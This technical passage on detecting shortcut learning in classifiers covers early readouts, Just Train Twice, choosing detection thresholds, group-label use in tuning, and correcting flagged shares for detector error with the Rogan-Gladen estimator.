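The formula is meant to give more weight to confident errors, but with the values used for Waterbirds (α = 0.05 and β = 4), the weight depends almost entirely on whether the readout is wrong. An error with a margin of 0.9 gets a weight of about 53, and one with a margin of 0.1 still gets 35.

They tried readouts after the first, second and third of the ResNet's four stages. The readout after the first stage worked best on both image datasets. On Waterbirds, the student reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.8%, compared with 87.5% for the best earlier distillation method. But the teacher was trained with true group labels, and the researchers also used group labels on validation data to choose the layer and the two constants.

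### Comparison with Just Train Twice

An older method uses errors at the network's output. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train an ordinary model, stop early, and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model with extra weight on these examples. Stopping early is essential because a model that has memorised its training data, as happens on Squares, makes no errors on that data.

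The next table compares the two methods on the Waterbirds training images. The middle columns follow from the recall, precision and enrichment that Liu and colleagues report for Just Train Twice (JTT). The last column is a lower bound on the share of each group that the early readout got wrong, worked out from the group's average weight, since no image can weigh more than e⁴, or about 55. (Tiwari and colleagues' appendix appears to have swapped the two kinds of bird, so the table matches the groups by size.)

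| Group | Images | In JTT's error set | Share of group | Early readout wrong, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| landbird, land (majority) | 3,498 | about 4 | 0.1% | 4% |
| landbird, water (minority) | 184 | about 68 | 37% | 71% |
| waterbird, land (minority) | 56 | 49 | 87.5% | 90% |
| waterbird, water (majority) | 1,057 | about 135 | 13% | 18% |

JTT's recall of 87.5% is for the smallest group only. For both minority groups together, its recall is about 49% and its precision about 46%. The early readout caught many more of the landbirds over water but also flagged more of the majority. The comparison is not quite fair to either method, because the early readouts came from a student whose shortcut was being corrected, while JTT's errors came from an uncorrected model.

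More than half of JTT's error set consists of waterbirds over water, for which the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the label is rare: only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. The early readouts also seem to partly detect rare labels. On CelebA, they gave blond women an average weight of 7.8, compared with 2.0 for women with other hair colours.

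The false flags helped correct the model. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds over water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. But when they replaced every image in the set with a random one from the same group, it fell only to 86.0%. The correction depended on the mix of groups in the set and hardly at all on which images represented them. High worst-group accuracy after retraining is therefore poor evidence that a detector flagged the right examples.

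JTT's results also depend on when the first model stops training. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 epochs worked well, but stopping much earlier or later did not. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the final worst-group accuracy was 62.5%. On MultiNLI, the error set contained 67.1% of the worst group at a precision of 2.2%, so it included about 30% of all training examples.

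### Two signals for different examples

Low prediction depth suggests that an example is cue-reliant. An early error suggests that it is shortcut-conflicting. The difference is easy to see for a network that has learned the background shortcut on Waterbirds:

| Image | Early answer | Final answer | Prediction depth | Early error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird over water | waterbird | waterbird | low | no |
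| waterbird over land, misclassified | landbird | landbird | low | yes |
| waterbird over land, classified correctly | landbird | waterbird | high | yes |

Counting low-depth images would include most of the majority groups, while counting early errors would leave out nearly all of them. Only misclassified minority images show both signals, so adding the two counts would count those images twice.

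Both signals also have causes other than a cue. Low depth is normal for typical examples of a class. Baldock and colleagues found that the easiest CIFAR-10 birds for a ResNet-18 were small garden birds, which may simply look most like birds.

Mislabelled examples often produce early errors. Baldock and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. The early layers tended to put these images in their original class, and only later layers put them in the false class that the network had memorised. If a landbird over land is mislabelled as a waterbird, the early readout will predict "landbird" and count as wrong, as it would for a real waterbird over land. In a dataset where 1% of labels are wrong and 1% of examples conflict with the shortcut, labelling mistakes could make up half of the early errors, even if the early readout is right on all other examples. Someone has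 to look at the flagged images to separate the labelling mistakes from the examples that conflict with the shortcut.

Inspecting the images may not always reveal which feature the network used. The ResNet-18 classified some images of birds flying against a blue sky as aeroplanes at a low depth. The blue background may have acted as a cue, or the bird's outline may have resembled an aeroplane's. Replacing the sky and running the network again would help to distinguish between these explanations.

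### Where in the network shortcuts sit

Early layers can also give the right label when the network's final answer is wrong. Baldock and colleagues picked out 100 validation images that had a high depth but would have had a low depth if the network had trained on them. The nearest neighbours at layer 4 classified 98% of these images correctly, while the full network classified only 25% correctly. If a cue takes effect only in later layers, an early readout can miss the examples where the cue misleads the model.

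Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested how much each part of a network contributes to a shortcut. They divided each network into six blocks and trained versions of it side by side on two kinds of data. In the clean data the cue was uninformative, and in the skewed data it nearly always matched the label. They also trained mixed networks, in which some blocks learned from clean data and the rest from skewed data. All blocks learned at the same time, so each could adapt to its neighbours. With every error measured on clean test images, they define

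encoding by the first k blocks = error(all blocks skewed) − error(first k clean, the rest skewed)

forgetting by the first k blocks = error(first k skewed, the rest clean) − error(all blocks clean)

Encoding is the error that would disappear if the first k blocks had learned from clean data. Forgetting is the extra error that remains when only the later blocks learn from clean data. For a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the error was 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. Encoding in the first two blocks accounted for about 18% of that gap, so training them on clean data would have lowered the error only to about 15%.

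The table shows how much each additional block added to encoding, as a percentage of the gap, for this network and for DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer. The cues are a watermark on CIFAR-10 pictures, the background in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA. The last row shows how much forgetting the sixth block added.

| | Watermark, ResNet-18 | Watermark, DeiT-Ti | Background, ResNet-18 | Background, DeiT-Ti | Gender, ResNet-18 | Gender, DeiT-Ti |
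|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, block 1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Encoding, block 2 | 10.5 | 40.3 | 11.7 | 19.1 | −3.2 | 5.1 |
| Encoding, block 3 | 26.1 | 39.5 | 18.9 | 30.3 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| Encoding, block 4 | 45.6 | 15.1 | 27.2 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 18.5 |
| Encoding, block 5 | 15.7 | 4.3 | 35.4 | 25.0 | 64.5 | 58.9 |
| Encoding, block 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| Forgetting, block 6 | 76.1 | 80.6 | 67.0 | 68.6 | 80.2 | 84.7 |

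No single block explained the whole shortcut in any of Tsoy and Konstantinov's settings. Encoding came before forgetting, which happened mostly in the last layer, but encoding sometimes happened late too. Gender, for example, was encoded mainly in the fifth of six blocks. The dataset and architecture together explained more than 80% of the variation in where encoding took place, and they conclude that corrections aimed at particular layers have to be chosen for each dataset and architecture.

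This seems to contradict Tiwari and colleagues, whose best readout on Waterbirds came right after the first two blocks of a ResNet-18 (as blocks are counted here), but the two studies measure different things. Encoding compares a block with what it would have learned from clean data. An early layer probably responds to blue and green even when trained on clean data, so a readout can find the background there even if the skewed data have changed the layer very little.

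On CelebA, early readouts already fail on nearly all of the minority group, which is odd if gender only enters the network in later layers. The rarity of blond hair may explain this, since an early layer that does badly on blond people in general would also fail on blond men. The readout would then be flagging the right group partly because blond hair is rare, rather than because the network relies on gender.

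Two studies of chest X-rays suggest that the layers where a shortcut shows up depend on the kind of cue. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes probes on ResNet-18 networks whose training data contained a planted cue that matched the disease perfectly. The probes were overconfident from the earliest layers when the cue was faint noise over the whole image, but mainly in later layers when it was confined to one spot. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports a similar pattern for natural cues in a ResNet-50, with signs of scanner noise in early layers and of chest drains in late ones. Murali and colleagues' maps, by contrast, showed drains in the initial layers of their DenseNet. Nobody has compared the three networks on the same images, so it is unclear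 whether the architecture or the method of measurement causes the disagreement.

There is less evidence for transformers. Tiwari and colleagues applied their method to DistilBERT, a small language model, and raised worst-group accuracy slightly above that of the best earlier distillation method on two text datasets. They did not report recall or precision for the model's early errors. In a vision transformer, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced a shortcut from graffiti to the class "freight car". The graffiti feature was in layer 9 and fed directly into the class feature in the final layer, so a readout from the first few layers might well have missed it.

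In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names as cues in film reviews and looked for the attention heads (the parts of a transformer that pass information between words) that responded to them. Some heads pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review, though not necessarily in an early layer. Switching off only those heads reduced the effect of the shortcut.

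## Setting the detection threshold for one model and one dataset

An early readout is either right or wrong about an example, but most other measures of a shortcut produce a number, such as an attribution share, a projection onto a concept vector or a prediction depth. The analyst has to choose a threshold to turn that number into a flag, and a threshold that worked for one model and dataset usually cannot be reused for another.

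### Why a cut-off does not carry over

Some scores have no fixed scale. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But the activations between the two layers become ten times as large, and so does every projection of them onto a concept vector of length 1. An analyst who used a cut-off of 5 would now need 50.

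Explanation methods also differ in the units of their scores. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, cut each recording into 100-millisecond segments, mask random stretches with silence or noise, and record how the classifier's output changes. They fit a simple second model that predicts the output from the pattern of masked segments. If the second model is a linear regression, a segment's score is a weight, which can be negative. If it is a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), the score measures how much the trees used that segment and is never negative.

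The forest's scores are also normalised. If they add up to 1, they average 0.033 in a three-second recording and 0.01 in a ten-second one. A cut-off of 0.02 would be below average in the shorter recording and twice the average in the longer one.

Scores also change during training. Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, tracked what share of the minority training examples could be found among a model's errors. The share fell quickly during training, but at different rates on Waterbirds and CelebA, so a stopping point that suits one dataset may be far too late for the other. In Tiwari and colleagues' training of their student network, the confidence of the early readouts' errors on minority images gradually fell, so a fixed cut-off on the confidence margin would have flagged fewer of these images over time.

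The right threshold also depends on the architecture and the cue. A prediction depth of 4 is late in a six-layer network but very early in DenseNet-121, and the meaning of an attribution share depends on the size of the cue. Percentiles would put these scores on the same scale, but flagging the top 5% always flags 5% of the examples, even if none is affected.

### Checking a sample by hand

The most direct way to set a threshold is to find out the truth for some of the examples:

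1. Decide whether "affected" means cue-carrying, cue-reliant or shortcut-conflicting.
2. Draw a random sample from each group, or from each class if the groups are unknown.
3. Determine which examples in the sample are affected.
4. Calculate the recall and false-positive rate for each possible cut-off.
5. Choose a cut-off and check it on a second sample.

A person can often see whether an image contains the cue, but checking whether the model relied on it requires editing the cue and running the model again.

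Finding enough affected examples takes the most work. If 2% of the images are affected, a random sample needs about 2,500 images to include 50 affected ones. If the detector catches 45 of those 50, the estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. Sampling more heavily from the high-scoring images reduces the work, provided that the recall calculation weights each image to correct for the uneven sampling. The sample must still include some low-scoring images, because the missed examples are among them. Pahde and colleagues' labelling loop covers only the top of the ranking, so it cannot measure recall.

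Human checks also contain mistakes. Pahde and colleagues' annotators missed some rulers and pacemakers, and an analyst who trusted such labels would set the threshold too high.

### Comparing with a model that has no reason to use the cue

If the cue is known and editable, one can train a second model on data where the cue doesn't help, either by removing it from every example or by shuffling it so that it appears equally often in every class. One then runs the detector on both models, using the same images that contain the cue. The second model's scores form a reference distribution for a model whose training gave no advantage to using the cue. Setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of these scores gives a false-positive rate of about 1%, as long as unaffected examples get similar scores under the model being tested.

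The "normal" and "spurious" models that Adebayo and colleagues trained can serve this purpose. For their false alarm measure, they compare the two models' explanations of the same image containing the cue. When the explanations are attribution maps, they use the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two pictures look. They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high, while two unrelated photographs score below 0.005. If the maps are very similar, no cut-off on them can separate the models.

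Shuffling the cue is usually better than removing it. A model that has never seen the cue may react to it just because it is unfamiliar. Bolaños and colleagues found a mild case of this in a model that recognises emotions in speech. The model gave some importance to a cough they had added to a recording, probably because its training data contained very few coughs. A model trained with shuffled coughs would have learned that coughs don't indicate any emotion.

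Comparing raw LRP scores with the reference model's can still mislead, because the scores add up to the model's output and a less confident model therefore has smaller scores overall. It is better to compare shares of the total. The reference distribution also doesn't measure recall, so a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate might catch nearly all the affected examples or hardly any.

### Looking for a gap

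Sometimes the scores fall into two clumps with few examples in between, and the threshold can go in the gap. This requires no labels and no second model. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use a version that avoids choosing a cut-off. They record the loss (the training error) of every example after every epoch, divide each class into two clusters with different loss histories, and use the smaller cluster as a proxy for the minority group. They use the whole history because the loss at a single epoch is informative only before the model starts to memorise the minority examples.

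On both Waterbirds and CelebA, the smaller cluster contained a notably higher share of minority examples than the training data as a whole. However, the method always produces two clusters, even when there is no shortcut. In the asymmetric datasets that Delzer and Bender used, class A has 250 images with each cue value, so neither group is a minority, but one cluster would still be smaller. Mislabelled examples can also have a high loss for many epochs and end up in the same cluster as real minority examples.

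Cues that vary continuously, such as watermark opacity or follicle size, may leave no gap in the histogram. A dip may also disappear when the bar width changes, so it helps to redraw the histogram with other widths and look at some examples on each side of the proposed threshold.

### Inspecting a fixed number of examples

An analyst with time to inspect 200 images can rank the dataset by score and take the top 200. The score of the 200th image becomes the threshold. This method works whatever scale the scores use, and it suits a search for unknown cues, where a few clear examples may be enough.

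But the number of flags depends on the analyst's time, not on how many examples are affected. With this budget, the analyst always flags 200 images (2%) in a dataset of 10,000, so recall cannot exceed 20% if 1,000 images are affected, and precision cannot exceed 25% if only 50 are. A single ranking may also put all the flags in one large group, so someone who wants to compare groups should reserve some flags for each.

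Zheng and colleagues used a similar rule to fill their probe set with the model's most confident predictions. They tried keeping 20% to 100% of the images. On Waterbirds, low percentages worked best, but the lowest left too few images to train on, so they treat the percentage as a setting to tune for each dataset.

### Planting a cue

Planting a cue gives the detector a target whose location is known. Bolaños and colleagues did this with IEMOCAP, a collection of emotional speech. They removed the silence from 40 recorded coughs and added a randomly chosen cough at a random point in each "happy" utterance. They trained a classifier on four of the five recording sessions and tested it on the fifth. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) for "happy" was 0.761 with the original recordings and 0.943 with the coughs added.

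They then explained the second classifier's predictions with a random forest, using silence as the mask. The explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, so a segment with a cough outscored a segment without one from the same recording about 92% of the time. Some of the misses may not be errors, because the classifier may use only part of a cough. In another experiment, with drum sounds, the best explainer's AUC rose to nearly 1 when they counted only the first quarter of a second of each target sound.

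A known target also helps to choose the detector. Silence worked better than noise as a mask in three of their tasks, but noise worked better for the drums. They also measured how much the classifier's output changes when the highest-scoring segments are masked, a common test of explanation quality that needs no known target. On the drum sounds, this test ranked the explanation method SHAP first, although SHAP was the worst at locating the drum hits.

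The study doesn't set a threshold for flagging recordings, since its AUC compares segments within one recording. One could set a threshold by summing the scores of the segments that contain the cough and comparing the totals for the two classifiers. One would also need to check which predictions depend on the cough. Only happy utterances had an added cough, so a model that followed the coughs perfectly would have reached an AUC of 1.0 instead of 0.943. Bolaños and colleagues had each recording with and without the cough, so they could have run the classifier on both versions and counted a recording as cue-reliant only if the prediction changed.

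A threshold set with a planted cue may not suit the real cue. For example, a cough is short and distinct, whereas the background noise in the Alzheimer's recordings was present throughout. The planted cue should resemble the suspected one and ideally be tested at several strengths. Training on data with a planted cue also produces a new model, whose scores may be on a different scale from those of the model in use. If the model in use already relies on a known cue, such as a watermark, it is better to insert that watermark into clean images and leave the model unchanged.

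### The same threshold in two groups

In this invented example, a classifier distinguishes horses from cats, and some of the photographs have a copyright tag. Removing the tag would change the prediction for half of the 1,000 tagged horses but only 2% of the 1,000 tagged cats. A detector is meant to flag these cue-reliant photographs. At threshold A, it has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. At the stricter threshold B, it has a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

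| Group | Affected | Threshold | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tagged cats | 20 | A | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| tagged cats | 20 | B | 14 | about 20 | 42% |
| tagged horses | 500 | A | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| tagged horses | 500 | B | 350 | 10 | 97% |

With threshold A, a flag on a horse is nearly always right and a flag on a cat is usually wrong, even though the detector has the same recall and false-positive rate in both groups. The reason is easiest to see in terms of odds:

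odds that a flagged example is affected = (affected / unaffected) × (recall / false-positive rate)

A flag multiplies the odds that an image is affected by the recall divided by the false-positive rate, which is 90/10 = 9 for threshold A and 70/2 = 35 for threshold B. Before a flag, the odds are 1 to 1 for the horses and 1 to 49 for the cats. For a flag on a cat to be right 90% of the time, recall would have to be 441 times the false-positive rate. With a recall of 70%, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.16%. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence would take nearly 1,900 unaffected cats with no false flags.

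One could therefore set a stricter threshold for cats than for horses. This makes sense when each flag leads to an action with serious consequences and should be equally reliable in both groups. But it requires knowing each photograph's group and having enough affected examples in each group to calibrate the threshold. Twenty affected cats are too few to estimate recall precisely. Group-specific thresholds can also hide the difference an analyst wants to measure. For instance, flagging the top 5% of each group flags the same share of both, however many examples are affected.

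A common threshold is the better default for comparing groups because the same score then leads to the same decision in every group. Error rates can still differ, for example if the tag is harder to detect on cats, so recall and the false-positive rate should be measured and reported for each group. Large differences are a good reason to use separate thresholds if the calibration samples are large enough.

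### What the flags are for

The best threshold also depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. It pays to flag an example if

odds that it is affected > (cost of a false flag) / (cost of a missed example)

If missing an affected example is 20 times as bad as inspecting an unaffected one, any example with a probability of being affected above about 5% is worth inspecting. By that standard, threshold A is reasonable even for the cats, because it catches 18 of the 20 affected photographs and someone has to inspect only 116.

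Reweighting also tolerates false flags, because a wrongly flagged example stays in the training data and only gets more weight. Tiwari and colleagues' flags had low precision but still improved worst-group accuracy, and in Just Train Twice some of the false flags helped.

False positives do much more harm when the flagged examples are deleted. With threshold A, deleting the flagged cats would remove 98 unaffected photographs along with the 18 affected ones. If wrongly deleting an example does as much harm as leaving an affected one in the data, deletion is justified only when the probability that the example is affected is above 50%.

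Deleting flagged examples can also do harm even when every flag is correct. Early errors and loss histories are used to find examples that conflict with the shortcut, such as waterbirds over land. Deleting these would make the background an even better predictor of the label, so the new model would probably rely on it more.

### Group labels in the tuning

Many methods that claim to need no group labels use them to choose their settings. Tiwari and colleagues describe their approach as independent of group membership, but they tuned it on group-labelled validation data and used worst-group accuracy on that data to decide when to stop training. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) uses validation group labels in the same way and notes that all the competing methods do too, including Just Train Twice. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group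 Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to select the final version of every model it compares, even for methods that make no other use of groups. This treats the methods equally, but it doesn't show how they would perform for someone without group labels.

Choosing the threshold that gives the best worst-group accuracy on validation data is circular if the aim is to find an unknown cue, because someone must already know the cue to label the groups. The chosen threshold works best for that cue and may be a poor choice for others.

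Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measure what happens without the labels by the Price of Unawareness:

Price of Unawareness = (best worst-group accuracy among all settings tried) / (worst-group accuracy of the setting with the highest average validation accuracy)

Both worst-group accuracies come from test data. A ratio of 1 would mean that the missing labels did not reduce worst-group accuracy. For Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, the ratio was at least 1.39 (86.7% divided by 62.5%). When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tuned three methods on Waterbirds by average accuracy, the chosen models had no better worst-group accuracy than models trained in the ordinary way.

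If the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, a model can raise its average accuracy by using the shortcut. A model that is unlearning a shortcut can also get temporarily worse on the majority group while it improves on the minority. This lowers average accuracy, so a rule that stops training when the average drops would stop too soon.

Zheng and colleagues avoid group labels by choosing the settings that give the highest accuracy on the class where the model does worst (worst-class accuracy). They use half of their held-out images to find shortcut directions and retrain, and the other half to choose the settings. When they applied the same procedure to Just Train Twice, its worst-group accuracy was 86.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 80.3% for ordinary training, but only 40.6% on CelebA, compared with 45.6% for ordinary training.

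In Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, which used group labels for tuning, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 44.1% to 77.8%. The two studies used different networks and training data, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. But worst-class accuracy is clearly a weak guide on CelebA. Only about 6% of the blond people are men, so a model can do very well on the blond class while getting most of the blond men wrong. In the Waterbirds validation data, half of each class belongs to a minority group, so errors on that group lower class accuracy much more.

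*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) proposes another substitute. It infers two "environments", parts of the validation data with different mixes of groups, and splits each by label into subsets. It then selects the model with the highest accuracy on its worst subset. This could work well if the subsets resemble the true groups. But if a trained model's behaviour determines both the environments and the flags, both may miss the same cue.

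There is also a good argument for keeping some group labels. Zheng and colleagues point out that earlier methods need them in the validation data to specify which biases to address, which the data alone cannot determine. A small labelled set is a reasonable requirement for someone who already suspects a cue and wants to find the rest of the affected examples. Papers that use such a set should describe their methods as needing few group labels, not none.

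### Keeping calibration data separate

A threshold chosen because it performs best on one sample will usually perform worse on new examples. Fitting the probe, choosing its threshold and measuring the share of affected examples should therefore each use a separate set of examples. All images from the same patient should go into the same set, as should all recordings from the same speaker.

The calibration examples should still be of the same kind as the examples being measured. A threshold chosen on validation images might have quite different error rates on training images that the model has memorised, as on Squares. To count affected training images, it is safer to calibrate on a random part of the training set and measure the rest.

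Small calibration sets are unreliable even when they are separate. Delzer and Bender had two validation images in each minority group, so accuracy there could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and correcting one mistake in such a group raised the mean accuracy over the four groups by 12.5 points. They call model selection in these conditions inherently unreliable. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC reached a mean group accuracy of 79.6% with the true labels and 86.8% with SpRAy's labels, although the two sets of labels were almost identical.

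### Stability across random seeds

A random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training examples. A different seed can produce a model with similar accuracy but different scores. Zheng and colleagues trained each model three times and reported how much accuracy varied, but not whether the method picked out the same examples or directions each time. Stable accuracy would not show that it did, because in Just Train Twice accuracy hardly depended on which images from each group the first model had flagged.

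A simple measure of agreement between two runs is

overlap = (examples flagged in both runs) / (examples flagged in at least one)

Suppose two runs each flag 100 of 1,000 examples, and 60 of the flagged examples are the same. The overlap is 60 of the 140 examples flagged by at least one run, or 43%. Two random selections of 100 would share about 10 examples, for an overlap of about 5%. The runs agree far more than chance would predict, but each doesn't flag 40% of the examples the other flags.

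The meaning of such disagreement depends on how "affected" is defined. The seed doesn't affect whether a photograph contains a watermark, so flags for cue-carrying examples should stay the same, and any changes are errors. Flags for cue-reliant examples may change because the models themselves differ, as Murali and colleagues' models did when the cue and the core feature were similarly difficult.

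To separate the two causes, one can keep the model fixed and change only the detector's seed. For the audio explanations, this would mean generating a new set of random masks for the same classifier. Bolaños and colleagues computed the confidence intervals for their comparison of explainers by resampling the test recordings, so the intervals don't show how much new masks would change the scores. If many flags change with the seed, the detector is too noisy for decisions about single examples. Averaging the scores over several runs of the detector would help. Averaging over several trained models would describe how such models tend to behave rather than how the model in use behaves.

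## Estimating and reporting the share of affected examples in each group

The share of a group that a detector flags at a fixed threshold usually differs from the share that is affected, because some flags are false and the detector misses some affected examples. Medical screening tests have the same problem. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a correction based on the test's error rates. The correction also works for shortcut detectors if it is clear what they are supposed to count.

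### Defining the count

All examples in a group have the same label and cue value, so either all or none of them carry the cue, and either all or none conflict with the shortcut. Only the share of cue-reliant examples can fall between 0% and 100%. A statement such as "12% of the minority group is affected" therefore makes sense only if "affected" means cue-reliant. To report a share of shortcut-conflicting examples, one needs a denominator that includes different cue values, such as a class, a hospital or the whole dataset.

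The meaning of an estimate also depends on the unit counted. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, used a text-reading model to look for pregnancies in 5,018,079 police reports of Texas car crashes. They count crashes in which the officer's written account records a pregnancy, so a crash involving two pregnant people counts once, and a pregnancy the officer didn't mention isn't counted. Their estimate is 5,467 crashes over nine years. They also found that officers had recorded only about 3% of the pregnant drivers expected from birth statistics, so 5,467 would be far too low as an estimate of the number of pregnant people in crashes.

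A count of shortcut examples can go wrong in the same way. If one patient has 20 X-rays with a hospital tag, 20 images are affected but only one patient is. Whether the model trained on the images also matters, as it did on Squares.

### Correcting the flagged share

Let f be the flagged share, r the detector's recall, a its false-positive rate and π the prevalence. Then

f = rπ + a(1 − π)

f − a = (r − a)π

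π = (f − a) / (r − a)

The first line adds the correct flags (a share r of the affected examples) to the false flags (a share a of the unaffected ones). The other two lines solve for π. In the invented example of horses and cats, threshold A flagged 11.6% of the tagged cats, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The correction gives (11.6 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 2%, which is the true share.

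Epidemiologists still use this estimator. Machine learning researchers, who often have one language model judge another's answers, now also use it to correct for the judge's mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both derive it for this purpose.

False flags and missed examples cancel out only when the prevalence is a/(a + 1 − r), where a is the false-positive rate and r is the recall. The flagged share is too high when the prevalence is below that value and too low when it is above. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points, with a recall of 87.1% and a false-positive rate of 3.2%. These errors cancel at a prevalence of about 20%, so a raw share of 20%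 stays about the same after correction, while a raw share of 5% falls to 2.1%. The paper prints raw and corrected values side by side, so readers can see how much the correction changes each result.

Affected examples are often rare in a class, so flags will tend to overstate their share even if the detector is fairly good.

### A worked case: the blur test on Waterbirds

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* uses a Gaussian blur to flag training images. The blur removes fine detail but leaves coarse shapes and colours, so land and water should still be recognisable. The paper gives the percentage of images flagged in each group. The counts below are calculated from those percentages and match the paper's totals.

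| Group | Images | Flags | Share of group flagged | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| landbird, land (majority) | 3,498 | 256 | 7.3% | 55.4% |
| landbird, water (minority) | 184 | 130 | 70.7% | 28.1% |
| waterbird, land (minority) | 56 | 39 | 69.6% | 8.4% |
| waterbird, water (majority) | 1,057 | 37 | 3.5% | 8.0% |

In the last two columns, the share of a group that is flagged describes the group, while the group's share of all flags is mostly useful for planning the work of checking them. The test flagged few of the landbirds over land, yet they account for more than half of all flags. The two groups of waterbirds received almost the same number of flags, although the test flagged one of them at 20 times the rate of the other.

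The test is meant to flag shortcut-conflicting images, so these percentages are its recall in the minority groups and its false-positive rate in the majority groups. They don't measure the share of images for which the model relies on the background. If the model recognises a waterbird only by the water behind it, its prediction should stay the same after the blur, and the image isn't flagged.

We want to estimate the share of each class that conflicts with the shortcut. The true share is 5.0% in both classes, since 184 of 3,682 landbirds are over water and 56 of 1,113 waterbirds are over land. But the test flagged 10.5% of landbirds and 6.8% of waterbirds. Someone who had only the flags would overestimate the problem in both classes and think it was about 1.5 times as common among landbirds as among waterbirds.

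The next table shows the flagged shares corrected with each class's own error rates and, separately, with the error rates for the whole dataset (a recall of 70.4% and a false-positive rate of 6.4%). The paper does not make these corrections, which are calculated from its published figures.

| Class | True share | Flagged share | Corrected with the class's own error rates | Corrected with pooled error rates |
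|---|---|---|---|---|
| landbirds | 5.0% | 10.5% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| waterbirds | 5.0% | 6.8% | 5.0% | 0.6% |

When the formula uses each class's own error rates, it has to return the true share, because those rates come from the same images as the flags. This match shows that the algebra is right, but not how well the correction would work on new data.

The estimates in the pooled column imply the correct total of 240 shortcut-conflicting images, but they put about 233 among the landbirds and 7 among the waterbirds. The pooled false-positive rate comes mostly from landbirds, whose predictions the blur changes more often, so it is too high for waterbirds and makes nearly all of their flags look false. The true share of shortcut-conflicting images is the same in both classes, but the correction has turned a moderate apparent difference into a tenfold one.

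*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models on biology questions. The judges were much better at marking one model's answers than the other's, so correcting both scores with the same error rates could give a confidently negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive. Fiedler recommends calculating J, the recall minus the false-positive rate, for each model before sharing error rates between them. A clear difference in J is a reason not to share error rates.

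But similar values of J are not enough, as Fiedler also notes. On Waterbirds, J is 0.63 for landbirds and 0.66 for waterbirds, which would easily pass this check, but the pooled correction still fails because the false-positive rates differ (7.3% and 3.5%). Comparing recall and the false-positive rate separately is safer.

### When the correction breaks down

The formula divides by J, so an error in the flagged share or the false-positive rate has a larger effect on the estimate as J shrinks. A one-point error in the flagged share changes the estimate by 1.25 points when J is 0.8 and by 10 points when J is 0.1. At J = 0, the detector flags affected and unaffected examples equally often, so its flags contain no information about prevalence.

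*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an automated quality check on a chatbot that takes food orders. In a batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, while human reviewers found 23 separate defects. Recall and the false-positive rate were both zero, so the correction becomes 0/0. If a shortcut detector flags nothing, the prevalence therefore remains unknown until someone has shown that the detector can find affected examples.

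Zhang and colleagues also had recall figures in different units, some for defects and others for recurring patterns of defects, and declined to combine them. Similarly, one can't use recall for patients to correct the share of images flagged, or recall for 100-millisecond segments to correct a share of whole recordings.

The false-positive rate matters most when affected examples are rare. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test. A separate validation study had found a recall of 94.1% and one false positive among 32 people without HIV, which gives a corrected prevalence of 2.4%. With no false positives, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%, and with two, it would have been below zero. The paper reports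 a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the 2.4% estimate.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) measured how often language models gave film, shop and restaurant recommendations that were not in the catalogue. Ravikumar used one of the same models to match titles. For films, only three hand-labelled titles were outside the catalogue, and here too the correction pushed rates below zero, for three of the four models. Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main result.

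A negative estimate means that the detector flagged fewer examples than its assumed false-positive rate predicts for a group with no affected examples. This can happen by chance, especially in a small group, or because the false-positive rate comes from data that differ from the group. Rounding the estimate up to zero hides the problem, so a report should also give the flagged share and the error rates.

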